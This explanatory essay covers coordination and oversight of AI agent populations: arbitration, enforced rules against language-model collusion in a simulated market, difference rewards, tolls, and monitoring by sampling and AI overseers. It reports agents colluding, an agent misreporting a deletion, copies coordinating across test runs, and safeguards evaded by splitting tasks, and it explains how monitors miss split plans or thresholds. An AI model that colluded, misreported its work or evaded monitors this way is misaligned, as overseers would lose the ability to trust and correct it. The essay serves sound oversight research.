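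Simulation can catch problems like this, but only if the simulated agents behave realistically. In the tax example, the evaders tried to evade taxes regardless of the rules, and everyone else always paid. A real agent might start evading once the tax went up.

### One conflict, from detection to ruling

Designers cannot foresee every conflict between agents, especially on an unknown planet. Yamakawa's distributed goal management system (DGMS) therefore has agents monitor one another's sub-goals and settle conflicts as they arise. The system is still only a design, and Yamakawa says it needs further research.

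Suppose the planet's power station produces 100 units a day. The glacier agent plans to use 70 of them to melt ice, and the building agent plans to use 60 to smelt metal. Each agent checks its own sub-goals against the common goal and finds nothing wrong, since settlers will need both water and shelter. A third agent, which monitors the plans of many others, notices that the two plans together require 130 units.

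Monitoring reduces computation for most agents, because the monitor compares their sub-goals with everyone else's for them. Several monitors could divide the planet between them, but they might then miss conflicts between agents in different regions. Monitoring also doesn't help with unreliable communication, because a monitor can check only the plans that reach it.

Next, another agent acts as arbiter. It estimates how much each sub-goal contributes to making the planet habitable, and both parties must accept its ruling. It might find that the water tanks are nearly full and that shelters have to be ready before winter, so it gives the building agent its 60 units and leaves 40 for the glacier agent. The agents don't vote. Yamakawa considers majority decisions pointless among programs that can be copied without limit, because an agent could win any vote by copying itself. A ruling saves the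 parties from negotiating, but the arbiter still has to make what may be the hardest calculation, predicting which use of the power will matter more.

The glacier agent now has to plan around 40 units. If it can't bring its sub-goals back into line with the common goal, another agent calculates and assigns new ones, such as laying a pipe from a nearby lake. This helps agents with little computing power or a poor understanding of the wider plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the glacier agent will understand the new sub-goal as the other agent meant it.

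All of this takes time, and if both agents are about to start drawing power tonight, the station could fail before the arbiter has decided. To deal with slow communication and calculation, the DGMS can suspend the doubtful actions, or even shut an agent down temporarily. But an order to stop travels over the same network as everything else, so if a storm has cut the link, the agent's check on itself is the only safeguard left. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a machine that halts while it is propping up a tunnel may bring the roof down. Designers would need a social law that settles beforehand how each kind of agent can stop safely.

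Finally, the system assigns roles according to what each agent can understand. The arbiter in this dispute needs to know about both ice and metal, while a simpler agent could do the adding up. But some agent has to judge how well the others understand their jobs, and it may be mistaken about that too.

### When the arbiter is the problem

An arbiter's mistake can do more damage than an ordinary agent's, because others must act on it. Suppose the water tanks are leaking and only the glacier agent knows. It would have kept melting ice, but the arbiter's ruling forces it to cut back. Yamakawa doesn't describe any way to appeal a ruling. The parties could at least be allowed to submit new evidence, and rulings could expire after a set time so that a mistake wouldn't last indefinitely.

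Yamakawa's argument also gives a reason to expect arbiters to be biased, since agents that look alike tend to trust and favour one another. Choosing arbiters for their understanding could make this bias worse, because the agent that best understands a glacier agent's work is probably another glacier agent. A panel with one member from each side and one from neither might help, if some agents belong to neither side. The parties shouldn't set the test themselves, as the agent working in Rust did when it picked tests that favoured Rust.

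Flaws that the arbiter shares with the parties are harder to correct, because they may never cause a dispute. Suppose every agent runs on the same model and takes "habitable" to mean free of all local microbes. The glacier agent and the building agent both sterilise the soil, the monitor finds this consistent with the common goal, and nothing will grow when the settlers arrive. Arbitration doesn't catch the mistake because the agents never disagree about it. An arbiter that runs on a different model is more likely to notice the mistake, but it may have learned the same misreading from similar training data.

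Someone outside the system could check a sample of the arbiters' rulings. If agent societies outgrow human management, as Yamakawa expects, other agents would have to supervise the arbiters, and the same questions would arise about those supervisors. People could still examine a few important rulings without managing the whole society.

When agents have different owners and no common goal, an arbiter can still enforce rules that the owners have accepted or that a government has imposed.

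### Enforced rules in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforced rules of this kind on language-model agents that ran competing firms. They used a Cournot market with two firms and two products, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes between rounds.

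The firms can gain by dividing the market. In the earlier study that the experiment was designed to replicate, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's, both products sell for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

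The researchers compared three versions of the market. In one, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In another, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices, and a warning that someone might be monitoring their decisions.

The third version used a governance graph, a public document that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as active and can receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200. A firm can regain good standing if its conduct improves. A monitoring program opens a case when output becomes too concentrated, each firm specialises too much, or the firms move in step. Another program applies the penalties and can make only the moves the document allows. Each round, both agents read a notice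 of their current status and how to improve it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance that the firm faces a penalty and S is what the penalty would cost. In the example above, colluding earns an extra $356 per round, and the lowest fine would take 35% of $1,800, or $630. A firm that cares only about profit should therefore stop if it thinks the chance of a fine is above about 57%. If the fine takes all its profit, a 20% chance is enough.

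They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and every pairing of the three. They rated the collusion in each run from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated each product's market had become.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
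| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforced rules worked much better than the written prohibition for all six combinations of models. The prohibition had no reliable effect, lowering the average rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Firms running on different models colluded about as much as firms running on the same one, so using a variety of models may protect less against collusion than one might hope.

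The threat of penalties alone rarely deterred every firm. In 81 of the 90 runs with enforced rules, at least one firm received a warning or a penalty, and firms received 427 fines in total, or nearly five per run. Most agents seem to have learned from being caught, but about a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

#### Was it the enforcement?

The penalties weren't the only difference between the written prohibition and the enforced rules. Agents under enforced rules also got fresh feedback every round, with specific advice to "diversify across commodities". Some of the improvement may have come from that advice. A version with the same notices and no fines would show how much. The researchers had also tried out several versions of the enforced rules in this kind of market before choosing one, whereas the written prohibition was a single fixed text. (They collected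 the final results in new runs, so the enforced rules didn't benefit from being scored on the runs used to choose them.)

The rating measures only some kinds of collusion. Suppose each firm in the example above made 30 units of each product. Neither would specialise or dominate a market, so the rating would be 0. But total output would be as low as under a perfect division of the market, both products would still cost $70, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it gets by competing. The monitoring program might catch this, because it also checks for firms whose quantities stay too similar. The fall in profits isn't conclusive evidence of less collusion, since it may partly reflect the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

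Written rules sometimes work. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, agents mostly followed the audit-record rule even under pressure from the rest of the group. That rule named a condition that an agent could easily check, and agents gave up little by obeying it. The market prohibition asked agents to give up profit while the rest of the prompt told them to maximise it. A written rule is probably enough when it is clear and agents lose little by following it, but it needs penalties when they can gain by breaking it.

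The monitoring program also avoids some of an arbiter's weaknesses. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model, so it doesn't share the agents' misreadings and they can't persuade it. This works because the quantities are public and the rule is numerical. The same method couldn't settle whether the settlers need water more than shelter. An agent society could use simple programs for cases that depend only on measurable quantities and keep its arbiters for disputes that require judgment.

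Someone also has to be able to collect the fines. The researchers ran the market, so they could deduct fines automatically, and neither firm could leave. An outside enforcer avoids the unravelling in Chassang's farming game, where the farms had to enforce the rules themselves, but it needs power over every participant. A city could make its rules a condition of using its streets. An online marketplace could do the same for sellers, but they might move to a rival that doesn't issue fines.

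## Designing rewards and markets so that local gain serves the common goal

Fines can make a harmful choice unprofitable once someone detects it. Designers who control an agent's reward can instead try to ensure that the harmful choice never increases that reward. They first need a common measure, G, a single number for how well the whole population is doing, such as the total value of a city's deliveries in a day. They then design each agent's reward so that an action raises the reward only if it also raises G.

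Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give a general way to align each agent's reward with the common goal, measured by G. Each agent's reward is G with the agent's action minus G without it. They named this reward the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. It is now better known as the difference reward.

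### Ten agents and one channel

Suppose ten agents can each send data through a shared channel or stay out. The channel slows as more agents use it. If n agents use it, each of them gets 10 − n units of value, so the total is G = n(10 − n). Agents that stay out get nothing.

If each user's reward is the value it gets, 10 − n when there are n users, agents keep joining as long as a new user's reward would be above zero. With eight users, a ninth agent gains 1 by joining, although this lowers the reward of each of the other eight by 1. A tenth would gain nothing, so nine agents use the channel and the total value is 9.

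The difference reward for a user is

n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

The fifth agent to join gets 1, but a sixth would get −1, so five agents use the channel and the total is 25, the highest possible.

| Users | G | Value per user | Difference reward per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

The rewards in the first scheme add up to exactly G, but Wolpert and Tumer point out that this isn't enough, because an agent can gain by reducing the others' rewards. The difference reward works because the term it subtracts from G doesn't depend on the agent's action, so if an agent changes its action and G rises by 3, its reward also rises by 3.

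Difference rewards have been tested on simulated data networks, where adding a link can raise costs if each router acts selfishly. In a road version of this effect, known as Braess' paradox, six drivers split evenly between two routes and each trip costs 83. After a new road connects the routes, every driver takes the lowest-cost path, and each trip ends up costing 92. In the simulations, costs were up to 32% higher when routers sent their own traffic by the lowest-cost path than when they learned from difference rewards. The learning routers almost always avoided the paradox, even though they had only rough estimates of the costs.

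### Why not pay every agent the total?

Designers could give every agent G as its reward. This would also stop the ten agents at five users, but it works badly in large populations because an agent can't tell what its own action contributed to G.

Suppose 100 agents share a larger channel worth n(100 − n) when n of them join, and each joins on 30% of days. One agent joining raises G by about 40. The other agents' choices typically move G by about 185 in either direction, so an agent rewarded with G might need many days to learn that joining helps. With a difference reward, the reward for joining is about 40, give or take 9.

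In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare rewarding every agent with the group's total payoff, G, to paying employees in share options, which works better in small companies than in large ones. They tested this with simple learning agents that repeatedly chose which of seven nights to visit a bar, where a night was worth little if the bar was too empty or too crowded. Rewarding every agent with G worked adequately with few agents but got worse as the population grew. Difference rewards, which subtract what G would have been if the agent's action were replaced with a fixed alternative, held up much better. The best version used an average choice as the alternative, rather than staying at home. Any subtracted amount keeps the reward aligned with G as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

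### When G is wrong

Difference rewards make agents better at raising G, whether or not G measures what people want. Suppose each user of the channel also does 6 units of harm to nearby residents, and G doesn't count this harm. Five users produce 25 units of value and 30 of harm. Two users would be best, producing 16 units of value and 12 of harm. People may also disagree about whether each user does 6 units of harm, or whether the harm belongs in G at all.

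A measure can also cover too short a period. Wolpert and Tumer show that routers that minimise the total routing cost of a network's current traffic can still raise its average routing cost over time, because their choices affect later congestion.

### Estimating the world without one agent

In the channel example, a formula gives the value of G with any one agent removed. Wolpert and Tumer's method needs only the formula for G and a record of what happened. It removes the agent's effects from the record and recalculates G, without predicting how the other agents would have responded.

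Teams of language-model agents are harder to treat this way, because removing one message may change everything that follows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that designers have to run the task again or rely on an approximate model of it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the work this takes grows with the length of the exchange and the number of messages. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), however, designers can change one contribution and rerun the rest when a team's transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. This might suit a team writing a report, but not one managing traffic in a real city, where events can't be rerun.

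Rewarding agents for their own contributions seems to help language-model teams learn. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) trained nine agents in a system that used only one agent's output at a time. The agents learned faster from rewards based on their contributions than from a shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that rewarding only the agent whose output the system uses is biased, because an agent can then gain by displacing a better one.

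Even a perfectly estimated difference reward can miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose 50 lorries block ambulances from reaching a hospital, when 40 would have been enough. Removing any one lorry wouldn't clear the street, so no agent's difference reward includes any of the harm. The street stays blocked even though each agent has made the best choice it can alone.

### Agents with other motives

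The method also assumes that agents respond only to their reward. Suppose training has left each agent with a preference for the channel worth 4 units. Agents then join as long as 11 − 2n + 4 is above zero, so seven use the channel and G falls to 21. Designers can correct this by subtracting 4 from the reward, but they often won't know about the bias.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses what designers can do when they know neither an agent's preferences nor its abilities. In their model, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. If more capable agents are also less biased, designers can use tests to decide how much freedom to give each agent, and do as well as if they had known its preferences and abilities from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and designers do best by giving every agent the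 same set of permitted actions.

When there are several agents, designers can make each agent's reward depend on what the others do. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this can reveal the agents' biases and bring the result close to the best possible, provided the biases follow a pattern that the designers know. The work is purely theoretical, and one of its strongest results assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, which may be true of training scores but not of money.

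Agents that respond only to their rewards can still defeat the scheme by colluding. The difference rewards total 5 with five users and 15 with three, so the ten agents could agree to take turns in groups of three. Each would earn three times as much on average, while G would fall from 25 to 21. A fourth agent could gain 3 by breaking the agreement and joining, but agents that meet repeatedly can sustain such arrangements, as the sellers that matched prices to the penny showed.

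### Tolls for agents with different owners

A city can't rewrite the rewards of a supermarket's agent, but it can change what the agent's actions cost. In the channel example, each new user takes one unit of value from each of the other n − 1 users. If the city charges a toll of n − 1, a user keeps

(10 − n) − (n − 1) = 11 − 2n

This is the difference reward again, and it works even if the owners don't care about G. Economists call it a marginal-cost toll, which *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) defines as a charge to each agent for the harm it does to others using the same resource.

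When agents value a trip differently, a toll also affects which of them travel. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), travellers value a trip at anywhere from 0 to 1, and congestion costs each of them an amount equal to the share of people travelling. Half of them travel when there is no toll. A marginal-cost toll reduces this to the third who value the trip most, and raises the total benefit, net of congestion costs, by a third.

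The users may not be better off. With five users and a toll of 4, each keeps 1 unit, just as each of the nine users did before. The city collects the other 20, so the owners gain only if it spends the money on something they value. But refunding the money equally to all ten agents would remove a sixth agent's reason to stay out, because it would lose 1 by joining and get 1 back through the larger refund. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) restates a more general result from economics, that a scheme usually cannot be efficient, reward honesty, let people opt out and balance its budget all at once.

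The same approach works for harm to outsiders. A tax of 6 on each user in the earlier example would cut the number of users to two. But someone has to measure the harm, and if the tax is too low, some of the harm remains unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

### Auctions

An auction can help when the city doesn't know how much each agent values something. Suppose a loading bay at eight in the morning is worth $90 to a hospital's agent and $60 to a supermarket's. In a second-price auction, both submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, the hospital wins, pays $60 and gains $30.

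That $30 is also the hospital's difference reward. With the hospital's agent present, the bay produces $90 of value. Without that agent, the bay would go to the supermarket and produce $60. Neither agent can gain by bidding dishonestly on its own. If the hospital's agent bids below $60, it loses a bay it could have had at a profit. Bidding above $90 changes the result only if another agent has bid more than $90, and then the hospital would pay more than the bay is worth to it. The two agents can still gain by colluding. If the supermarket's agent agrees to bid nothing, the hospital gets the bay for free and they can split the $60 it saves.

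Language-model agents don't always find the honest strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran 30 auctions of this type with each of two models. One model always bid exactly what the item was worth to it. The other did so only 3.3% of the time, though its bids were usually close. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most, because the errors were too small to change who bid highest. The paper also tried to have three agents divide resources fairly, but only 4.2% of those trials produced usable results. *Learning from synthetic labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of auctions and found that language models behaved much like human bidders who dislike risk.

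### Equal budgets

In an ordinary auction, a rich supermarket can outbid a poor clinic whose need is greater. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. A high bid would then reflect how much a user wants something compared with what else the currency could buy, rather than the user's wealth. If two agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for currency to spend on a request its user cared about more.

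The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test. An allocation passes if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy, and they cite early evidence that such agents negotiate better deals for their users. Suppose two users each buy 50 hours of computing, and one has an agent that gets twice as much done per hour. Neither envies the other's 50 hours, so the allocation passes the no-envy test, but one user gets twice as much finished work. If that user can earn money from the work and buy a better agent, the gap will grow. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would be left out unless the city made other arrangements for them.

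The scheme must also stop people from claiming more than one budget. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan. A similar problem arises in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated marketplace for language-model agents, where a seller with many fake identities could flood the market with fraudulent listings.

### Mission economies

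Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which agents earn currency for contributing to a public goal such as slowing climate change. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can direct markets towards large social problems. In the terms used above, the mission defines G and the currency is the reward.

When several agents contribute to one result, such as when one agent answers a question with help from three others, Tomašev and colleagues want each to receive credit according to how useful it was. This requires estimating each agent's contribution, even though the agents' owners have a reason to exaggerate it.

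Critics argue that human mission economies oversimplify problems, rely too much on control from the top, favour particular industries and harm goals outside the mission. Tomašev and colleagues think agent economies could help with some of these problems but may not fully solve them. Agents may also find ways to earn the currency without serving the mission. For example, if a city rewarded quiet deliveries but measured noise only at the customer's door, lorries could park round the corner and wake people on another street.

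### Liability

Tolls and auctions set a price before an agent acts, while liability makes someone pay afterwards for any harm. An agent's owner who expects to pay for all of the harm has a reason to prevent it.

It is difficult to hold agents responsible for harm that they cause as a group. If 50 lorries block the street outside a hospital and an ambulance can't get through, each owner can truthfully say that the street would still have been blocked without their lorry. The group can't use the same excuse, because without it the ambulance would have got through. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, much as it treats a company.

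A court would still have to divide the bill among the owners. If it charged all 50 equally, each would pay 2% of the damage, and a careful owner would pay as much as a careless one. The owners' best response would be to agree on staggered delivery times, which is what the city wants. But purchasing agents that have never communicated and happen to order on the same morning may not count as a coordinated group.

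### How language-model agents respond to incentives

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested several incentives on six language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with two players and two choices. Without any intervention, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The researchers added text to the prompt describing payments, penalties, binding contracts, messages between the players or a trusted mediator. All five raised this rate on average, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. But in games of chicken, where two players head towards a collision and each wants the other to swerve, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%. When the models learned that the other player would swerve, they often went straight on. The agents only read descriptions of these arrangements, so the results don't show how they would behave after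 months of earning and losing money.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the incentive. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a resource. In one two-agent version, each agent bid 0.5 at equilibrium and made a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round only moved to the equilibrium, while agents told that everyone would gain by bidding less cut their bids sharply. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9. Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, which it is for the bidders, but to the seller it looks like collusion, because bids of 0.1 reduce revenue from 1 to 0.2.

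Evidence from larger markets is mixed. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in markets where buyers and sellers both post prices, language-model traders were worse than people at reaching the price that balances supply and demand. In *Agent Bazaar*, some firms undercut one another until the market collapsed. This is the opposite of collusion, but it can also leave customers without a supplier. Larger models weren't reliably better, but a small model trained specifically for these markets outperformed all the others tested.

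Markets have worked well inside teams of agents. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which agents bid for the right to act, paid one another and went bankrupt if they did badly. The group beat stronger single systems on five kinds of task, including mathematics and financial research. But the designers set the rewards for the whole group, so the experiment didn't test whether a market can reconcile owners who want different things.

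Taxes have had less direct testing. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) modelled households that could farm or fish. A tax on social harm kept both activities going, whereas prompting the language models to be altruistic led to a mostly farming economy. That result describes the equilibrium of the taxed game, which real agents might not reach.

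Equal-budget auctions, mission economies and group liability remain proposals. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small pilots, such as managing a campus energy grid, sharing water among farms or running a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles.

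## What oversight of a population of agents requires

Overseeing a population of agents means watching it closely enough to understand what is happening, and being able to step in. Tolls, fines and rulings work only if someone knows what the agents did. For example, a city can't charge lorries for blocking the street outside a hospital unless it knows that an ambulance was late, that lorries caused the delay, and who sent them.

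How much an overseer can do depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts from this difference. An organisation that runs all the agents can inspect, test and stop any of them. Organisations that share a marketplace each see only their own agents, so they need common rules and someone to apply them. On the open internet nobody has authority over the whole population, and an organisation can control only how its own agents deal with strangers.

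### Which agents exist and who answers for them

An overseer first needs a list of the agents and of the people or organisations responsible for them. Every running copy needs its own entry, because copies of the same model can do different things. Reid and colleagues describe how organisations can lose track when several agents log in through one shared account, or when one agent works for several people without recording whose request it is carrying out. An organisation can fix both problems with the kind of system it already uses to manage its employees' access.

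The list also has to show what each agent is currently allowed to do. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

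Keeping a list of agents is much harder when anyone can add them. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or one owner for every 88 agents. An owner with many agents can have them recommend one another, so a reputation system can count one owner as dozens of satisfied customers. An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name.

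*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner before it could enter a market. This could work in a marketplace that can turn agents away, but nobody can make the owner of a privately run agent on the open internet register it. A verified identity also doesn't show whether an agent is safe, only whom to ask about it.

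### Records that fit together

Suppose a hospital runs out of a drug. The hospital's agent recorded an order, the wholesaler's agent recorded a shipment, and the delivery agent recorded that it prioritised another parcel. If each organisation keeps its own log with its own order numbers, an investigator may be unable to connect the three entries. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did. Tomašev and colleagues would also chain the entries by including in each one a code computed from the previous entry, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

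These methods protect a record from tampering but don't ensure that it is accurate. A signature shows only that an organisation stands by what it wrote. Agents' own reports are especially unreliable, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and almost unlimited control of their own computers. One agent reported that it had deleted a researcher's secret, but it had reset its own email program and the message was still recoverable. A log should therefore take its facts from the email system rather than the agent.

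The researchers were looking for failures and ignored the security advice that came with the agents' software. Their study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

A complete log would also expose trade secrets and patients' details, which gives organisations a reason to withhold records. A marketplace could ask them to share only who dealt with whom, when, and what they exchanged, and demand the rest if investigators need it.

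### Testing the group before release

Developers still mostly test models one at a time. They describe their tests of each new model in a "system card", and in August 2026 Anderson could find only two kinds of group test in these cards: basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents can do, and the competitive version of the vending machine simulation. This is a serious gap because, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov conclude in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), people have to judge a system's effects at the level of the whole system.

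To test a group, Reid and colleagues would put the agents in a closed environment, with the tools and connections they will have once deployed, and let them interact for many rounds. Testers would start with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then add more as they gained confidence. To see whether the group contains faults or spreads them, they would also delay messages, corrupt a result halfway through a task, or switch off an agent that others rely on.

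Such tests require many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. An operator with ten kinds of agent can form 120 groups of three, so testing every group that thoroughly would take about 36,000 runs. Results on one task may also be a poor guide to results on another, as with the Mythos Preview teams.

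Testers also have to isolate runs from one another. Anderson reports that during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs.

When agents from several companies will interact, no company can test the whole group alone. The companies could run joint tests, or each could build stand-ins for the others' agents. Tests with stand-ins provide weaker evidence because each company has to guess how the others designed their agents. Even the results of joint tests go out of date as agents build up memories, owners update them and new agents join.

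### Watching the whole population

Some harms don't appear in any single agent's record, so overseers need measurements of the population. A city could count the lorries within 500 metres of each hospital. A marketplace could track how closely sellers' prices move together, how much computing power one group of agents controls, or how fast new agents appear.

An unusual measurement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Prices may rise together because sellers are colluding or because their wholesaler raised its own price. Overseers can tell these two causes apart only if they also know the sellers' costs.

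Agents may also adapt to whatever overseers measure. If a marketplace investigates any seller that makes more than 100 trades a minute, agents can learn to make 99. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some measures to be secret and to change over time, as in a financial audit. But a secret measure can't show firms where they stand and how to improve, as the governance graph did in the simulated Cournot market. Owners also can't challenge a penalty if they don't know what triggered it. A marketplace could publish the rule, such as a ban on fixing prices, and keep secret only how it looks for violations.

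Some evidence suggests that population records are useful. Magistrali and Shani relied on them to forecast accurately how adversaries would sway a group, though only for 12 agents and one kind of decision. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to take such measurements on the open internet.

### What a 1% sample misses

People could also read a random sample of what the agents do. Suppose a city's agents have a million interactions a day, 100 of them harmful, and inspectors check each interaction independently with a probability of 1%. The inspectors would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one harmful interaction that day.

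On average, the reviewers catch one harmful interaction and miss 99. They have to read about 10,000 interactions a day, which would take 42 people eight hours at two minutes per interaction.

Rare harms are much easier to miss. With ten harmful interactions a day instead of 100, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%, and inspectors would have to check 26% of all interactions to raise it to 95%. If there is only one, they have a 1% chance of finding it, and if it is a disaster, the damage will probably be done by then. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every harmful interaction they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 drops from 63% to 39%.

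The odds of catching a harm are even lower when it is visible only across several interactions. Suppose 100 harmful plans are each split into two messages that look innocent separately. An inspector has to draw both halves of a plan to catch it. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 for any one plan, and the chance of catching even one of the 100 is about 1%. With three messages per plan, it falls to about 1 in 10,000. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting up a task, and Anderson cites research showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails against this method.

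Inspectors can do much better by sampling whole tasks. If they pick 1% of tasks and read every message connected to each, their chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful plans returns to 63%. This requires records that link different agents' messages. Sampling tasks wouldn't help with 50 lorries that block a street by coincidence, since they share no task, so the city has to count the lorries.

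### AI overseers

An AI overseer can check every interaction quickly enough to stop some of them. If it catches 95% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 1,000, then out of the city's million interactions it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Five people could review all of these in a day, while reading a 1% sample would take 42. But more than nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking carefully.

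A second overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two overseers that each miss 5% of harmful interactions would both miss only 0.25% of them if their errors were independent. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they still miss 5%, and the second adds only cost. In one case described by Shapira and colleagues, two agents received a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and to have lost control of his usual account. Both correctly judged the message fake, but they relied on evidence from the account the sender claimed to have lost, and each then took the other's agreement as confirmation.

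Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, because whatever makes one copy of a model misbehave may affect other copies too. Developers usually monitor with a different model, but rarely with one from a different family. Mixing models protects better against shared blind spots than against collusion, which it did little to prevent in the simulated Cournot market.

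Agents may also learn to hide from an overseer. Rewarding agents for good scores from a monitor trains them to avoid detection as well as to behave well. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. They also suggest rewording messages between agents before delivery, which can destroy many hidden signals but not all.

#### Checking the overseers

People can't recheck everything an AI overseer does, but they can plant cases whose answers they already know. If the overseer catches 95 of 100 planted cases, it probably catches most real ones of the same kind. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the overseer catches everything, because one that misses 3% of such cases still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100.

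Planted cases cover only the harms people have thought of, and an overseer that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. People therefore need to read a sample of the interactions the overseer passed as harmless as well. Planted cases also work for testing human reviewers, and Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue to see whether they are still paying attention.

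A population of agents may eventually outmatch its overseers. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say this needs much more research as groups of agents become more capable.

### Members that report problems

The agents see far more than any central monitor. Chassang compares misbehaving agents to insurgents who hide among civilians. Armies learn about insurgents mainly from those civilians, who talk more readily when they receive security and services. Chassang concludes that designers should train agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence, and explain it briefly to people or other agents.

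Even unreliable witnesses would help if there were enough of them and they decided independently. If five agents see a harmful act and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 67%. If the five are copies that always make the same choice, the chance of a report is still only 20%.

There is a little evidence that agents warn one another. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had asked both it and another agent, Mira, to move files around. Doug warned Mira that this looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting note of this in Mira's memory files. Agents' reports can also do harm. In another case from the study, agents passed on libellous claims.

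Anderson knew of no evidence, as of August, that any of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 had tried to report or stop the others. Agents need to be willing to report others, and they need a channel that the reported agents can't read or block. A marketplace would have to check reports before acting on them, because a seller's agent could accuse a competitor to get it suspended.

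### Monitors held in reserve

Chassang also suggests keeping some capable models out of general use. Doctors save certain antibiotics for infections that resist everything else, because bacteria that rarely encounter a drug have little chance to become resistant to it. Similarly, agents can't adapt to a monitor they have never encountered. The comparison also implies that weak safeguards can do harm, since agents that repeatedly encounter them without being stopped can learn to get past stronger ones.

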